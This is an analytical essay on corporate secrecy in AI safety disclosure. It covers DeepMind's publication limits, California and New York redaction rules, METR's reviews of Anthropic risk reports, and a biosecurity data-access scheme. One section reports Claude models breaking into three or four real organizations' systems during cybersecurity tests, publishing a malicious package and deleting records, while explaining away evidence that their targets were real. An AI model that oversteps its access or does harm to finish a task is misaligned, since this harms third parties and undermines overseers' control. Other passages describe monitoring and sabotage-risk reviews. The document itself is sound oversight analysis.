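In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers could delay some papers for up to six months and block others. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals before publishing.

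DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Its scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead. That reason makes sense for a paper explaining a new way to train Gemini, Google's main AI model. Many companies protect such information, and a six-month delay is temporary, although the field moves so fast that a rival may have little use for the paper by then.

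The reason fits some of the other papers much less well. Managers also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Rivals can test Gemini themselves, so they would learn little from a published comparison, but customers and regulators would benefit from it. If the scientists are right, DeepMind failed the test of publishing unwelcome news.

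DeepMind also reportedly blocked work on weaknesses in other companies' models to avoid seeming hostile. Fear of guiding attackers could have been a good reason to delay such work. *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog summary of the newspaper's report, includes the reply that DeepMind follows a responsible disclosure policy for security flaws. Such a policy would explain why a paper came out late, but not why it never came out. Outsiders can't resolve the conflict between the two accounts without knowing which papers DeepMind stopped and what happened to the flaws they described.

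Scientists whose papers were rejected may be judging DeepMind too harshly, and most of this research had nothing to do with pandemics or cyberattacks. But the public learned about the rules from employees who talked to a newspaper, and DeepMind acknowledged the change only afterwards, whereas Bok and Thompson ask for such rules to be disclosed first.

Some DeepMind employees say their contracts make such conversations risky. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that contracts for some London staff forbid them to criticize Google even after they leave. Google says it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed its terms for new employees (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Staff want the company to remove the clause from existing contracts too. One told the Post that even an unenforceable clause serves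 "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

Fear of guiding attackers can't justify a ban on criticism. An employee can call the company reckless without revealing anything dangerous, and an ordinary duty of confidentiality would still cover a pathogen recipe. If Google really doesn't intend to enforce the clause, it would lose very little by removing it. As long as the clause remains, readers can infer less from how few DeepMind employees have complained in public.

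### Claude's unauthorized access

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models were taking part in hacking exercises run with a testing company, Irregular. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

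Nolan thought such incidents could threaten the planned stock market listings of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also acted quickly. It began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, tried to notify the organizations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler contrasts this with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which had contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the activity to its own test.

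Anthropic deserves somewhat less credit than this suggests. It started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed that break-in on 21 July, although the earliest of Anthropic's own three incidents dated from April. Disclosing after a rival is less embarrassing than disclosing first. Once Anthropic had told the victims, it also couldn't count on keeping the incidents quiet. Still, an evasive company could have avoided the problem by not searching 141,006 test runs.

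Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organizations. That reason is plausible, because a transcript could identify a victim and show exactly how the model got in. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript from the Mythos 5 incident and has since done so. It gave no date for the others, saying only that it would work to release them when it could.

The weak part of the July post was its interpretation of the incidents. Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models. It argued that the models had thought they were in a simulation, and was somewhat reassured that the newest one had stopped when it realized its target was real.

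Anthropic later corrected much of this. On 31 August it added two faults in the models to its account, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. When researchers reran the newest model from points in its transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also disclosed in the assessment that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had not mentioned, and that the first search had missed a fourth incident, from January.

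All of these corrections made the incidents look worse. Anthropic says its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, which is plausible for a post published a week after the review began. But haste alone should produce errors in both directions, and the original errors all favoured the company. That suggests some wishful thinking in July, though hardly a plan to deceive, since Anthropic found and published the corrections itself. It could have avoided most of the problem by reporting the facts in July and leaving the question of blame open.

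Anthropic's own search missed the fourth incident. It came to light while the company was gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, which has since agreed to investigate all four incidents.

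## Who can check what a company withholds?

Regulators, outside evaluators, vetted researchers and a company's own employees can assess information that the company withholds from the public. The company usually decides what they see and may also influence what they publish. The fullest record comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It found the early redactions reasonable, though most were commercial. The withheld material mattered more in the later reviews.

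### California's redaction clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a transparency law for advanced AI in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

A company may redact these documents when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the redacted information for five years. But it must give the description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it can be vague if an exact description would reveal the secret.

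The law does not list embarrassment, liability or the share price as reasons for withholding information, but it does list trade secrets, so a company can lawfully withhold something for purely competitive reasons. Trade secrets and public safety are listed separately, and a reader should usually be able to tell which one a company used. However, the law doesn't specify how detailed a justification must be, and readers have no right to appeal a poor one.

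The law also doesn't provide for anyone to read the originals routinely. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

A larger gap is that the clause covers only redactions from a document, while the law requires summaries of the risk assessments. Leaving an awkward finding out of a summary isn't a redaction, so the company doesn't have to justify the omission. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

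The company whose model helped eight in ten novices shut down a replica water plant would probably break the law if it wrote that its tests had found no cause for concern. It could probably write that the tests had "raised important questions" without breaking the law.

California officials learn some things that the public doesn't. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public-records law does not cover these reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual overview of the incidents, with the details anonymized and combined.

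### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. In a footnote on disclosure laws, Amodei treats both laws as leaving room to withhold weapon-making steps.

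In the version of the bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, companies could redact the public copy of their safety protocol, but the attorney general could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. An official could then check whether the public redactions were justified.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) uses a similar approach. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework and a report on each model that might pose a systemic risk. They publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce such risks, and the summaries may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

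These are again two separate grounds, but the code doesn't require companies to tell the public which one justified each cut. The public is entitled to more explanation in California, though the regulator there sees less than Europe's does. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

### What METR saw

Anthropic has given METR documents that the public can't see, and METR has published reviews of them. The reviews cover AI systems that might cause a catastrophe on their own or greatly speed up research. They don't cover misuse, but they are the best available evidence of how a company uses redactions.

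| METR's review | Non-public material METR saw | How much it affected METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, an internal critique, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | It supported one conclusion, that the findings also applied to a newer model |
| March 2026 | Full report, a draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | The redacted passages had little influence |
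| May 2026 | Extra internal material, some of it from the earlier review | METR's stated reasons for agreeing with Anthropic were its own tests and the public record |
| October 2026 | Internal version of one report | It made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker |
| November 2026 | Private version of the same report and extensive internal data | It made a warning threshold look closer, and perhaps already crossed |

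METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers four questions about the redactions: what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether any missing text affected the reviewers' disagreements with the company.

Anthropic had cut fairly small amounts of text, mainly about how it trains its models and how they differ from one another. It said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercial information, and METR agreed with both reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Readers couldn't have checked this because they had no way to see an unmarked cut.

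METR recommended that Anthropic summarize some evidence it had withheld about how much more capable its newer models were. In response, Anthropic described what it had shown METR but kept the figures secret. METR relied partly on this evidence when it agreed that Anthropic's conclusion also applied to a later model, Claude Opus 4.1. Readers had to trust METR about the figures, but they at least knew they were doing so.

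### Which reason did Anthropic give?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a rare count of a company's reasons for withholding information. Anthropic made five redactions, and labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security.

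METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with fairly little downside. In the earlier example of 100 firms, this kind of check made silent firms' stated reasons for withholding information more believable.

Only one of the five redactions therefore relied on public safety, the reason leaders usually give for being vague. This doesn't show that the safety reason is a pretext, since Anthropic could have claimed that all five passages were dangerous but openly labelled four as commercial. Five redactions are too few to establish a general pattern, and none of METR's five reviews assessed a report's section on biological weapons, where fear of guiding attackers should justify many more cuts. An outside review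 of the redactions in that section would be a much better test of whether companies withhold details to avoid guiding attackers.

Anthropic also told METR many things in private messages that were never in the report, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included them. For example, Anthropic said that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems. Readers would have seen no redaction mark for this information, because Anthropic had never put it in the report.

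### What reviewers find by asking

Reviewers can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Similarly, preparing for METR's review of the unauthorized access exposed the fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Neither mistake looks deliberate. Preparing evidence for a sceptical outsider seems to have made Anthropic check it more carefully.

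A reviewer can also find that the evidence is weak even when the secrecy is reasonable. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of risk was very low. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small survey of its staff and, in its summary, had counted a missing answer as a no.

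METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It ended up agreeing because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field suggested that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in this way. Publishing more of the survey might have exposed the problem sooner, but it wouldn't have improved the survey.

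### When the hidden material was less reassuring

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

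Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers therefore learned which conclusion the missing examples supported without seeing them. Outside reviewers can report what secret evidence supports in almost any case, however dangerous the secret, and this is often what the public most needs to know.

The following month, METR published a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure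 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

This time the public saw much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

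Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its reason could be commercial, safety-related or both. Anthropic doesn't want rivals to catch up, and a company that fears AI is advancing too fast also has a safety reason not to speed up other developers. California's law treats trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds for withholding information, but the same fact can qualify under both. So even if a company labels its reason honestly, readers can't tell which one mattered more to it.

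The November reviews also led to a comparison of the public and private versions of the August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

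METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

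The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted much of its doubt. This is vagueness about judgement, which is hard to justify. Even a rival would learn little from the words "perhaps more than two". Anthropic could have told readers how uncertain it was and still kept its data secret.

### Claude's objection to a redaction

Anthropic also asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of the model access to internal documents, messages and code, and the model spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything, or redacted too much.

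Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how well the company's models are aligned. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

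Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the other two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. But it released the report without the summary Claude had suggested, so readers knew only that something important was missing.

Claude is not an independent reviewer, as it pointed out, because Anthropic trained it and the report was about Claude models. Its review was also short, so it may have missed a good reason for the redaction. But it had broader access than METR's October reviewers, who saw only the report. Its conflict of interest also makes its objection more believable in one way, since a model biased towards Anthropic would be unlikely to complain that Anthropic was hiding too much.

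Other parts of the report suggest that Anthropic didn't hide everything embarrassing. It disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered about 133 million exchanges on platforms used by contractors, and in hindsight it raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing much that it didn't have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

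A thorough outside review could test that assumption. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request one but had not done so when the report came out. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, but Anthropic could act on Claude's suggestion of a summary without anyone else's help.

### Letting someone else keep the secret

Reviewers read a secret once and report on it. A company or research team can also hand the secret to an independent body, which decides who else may see it. Microsoft did this with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), a study of DNA screening.

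Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that checks DNA orders. Working only on computers, they used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. These had different sequences but might still work the same way, and four screening tools missed many of them.

Before publishing, the researchers alerted the software's makers and helped them develop fixes. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The 3 percent miss rate is uncomfortable to publish, but it shows legislators and DNA companies how much of the problem remains.

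Publishing the altered sequences would have been far more dangerous, because an attacker could try ordering the ones that the software still missed. Microsoft therefore arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to control access to the sensitive data and methods:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, employer and purpose.
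2. Biosecurity experts review the application.
3. If they approve it, the researcher signs an agreement that limits how they can use and share the material.

The most hazardous material has stricter controls. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to run the system.

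The American advisory board had no system like this for the H5N1 papers. Microsoft's arrangement also lets critics repeat the work, which they could not do from a company's summary.

The committee might still reject a capable scientist from a country with few well-known laboratories, or approve someone who later leaks the data. Microsoft's funding could create a conflict of interest, though a smaller one than if Microsoft approved the applications itself. Microsoft also had less reason to be secretive than AI companies often do, because the main weakness was in other organizations' software. AI companies could use the same system for the questions and answers in their own biological tests, but that would give outsiders the means to show that the models are more dangerous than the companies have said.

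### Employees who speak up

Employees may already know what a company is withholding, even when a reviewer doesn't know which questions to ask. California's law forbids developers of advanced AI from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim, but doesn't have to be right.

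If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing in response.

These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw an alarming test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. To be protected, a report must also go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This part of the law would not protect an employee who gave the same information to a newspaper.

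That limit makes sense for a pathogen recipe, which an official can assess without publishing, but less sense for a forecast of the odds. An employee who thinks the public has heard a falsely reassuring estimate can tell the attorney general, but the attorney general is not allowed to tell anyone else.

### Reviewers and governments have limits too

Outside reviewers usually depend on the company's permission. California's law makes large developers publish their approach to outside assessment and how much outsiders took part in assessing each new model. But it doesn't require them to hire or admit a reviewer, so a company could truthfully write that no outsider took part.

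METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, and would need Anthropic's cooperation to do similar work again. A reviewer in this position might hesitate to publish a harsh verdict, even if nobody threatens it. METR's criticisms in May and October are some evidence that it hasn't held back, but outsiders can't know whether it left anything out.

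A reviewer with access to a company may still be unable to verify what the company says. In 2025 METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies. A company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so.

A company's right to redact a review is easier to defend than a right to veto it. A reviewer might accidentally include a dangerous detail, which the company is well placed to notice and can redact. A veto would also let the company suppress a verdict that contains no such detail. Anthropic had a veto over the reviews in March and October 2026, though it allowed both to be published. For the November reviews, METR described only a right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used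 that right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

The same practice can work with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents that might operate without permission. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted additional information important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets, so a company would struggle to justify forbidding it.

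Governments can require companies to give them access, but they may be no more open with the public than companies are. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release information about how the framework worked.

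Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published the exact test questions, companies could train their models to pass, and if they published all the results, some might show attackers what a model does best. But those reasons don't justify hiding the basic rules, such as who chooses the tests, what happens when a model fails, and whether a company can appeal. Thompson's argument for debating secrecy in public applies more strongly to governments than to AI companies.

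The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government body can test dangerous abilities and still publish useful findings. In its reports on simulated cyberattacks, the institute names the models, describes the conditions in general terms and says whether the models succeeded. If the United States published similar reports, Americans could learn a good deal about whether a company's private test results justify its public statements.
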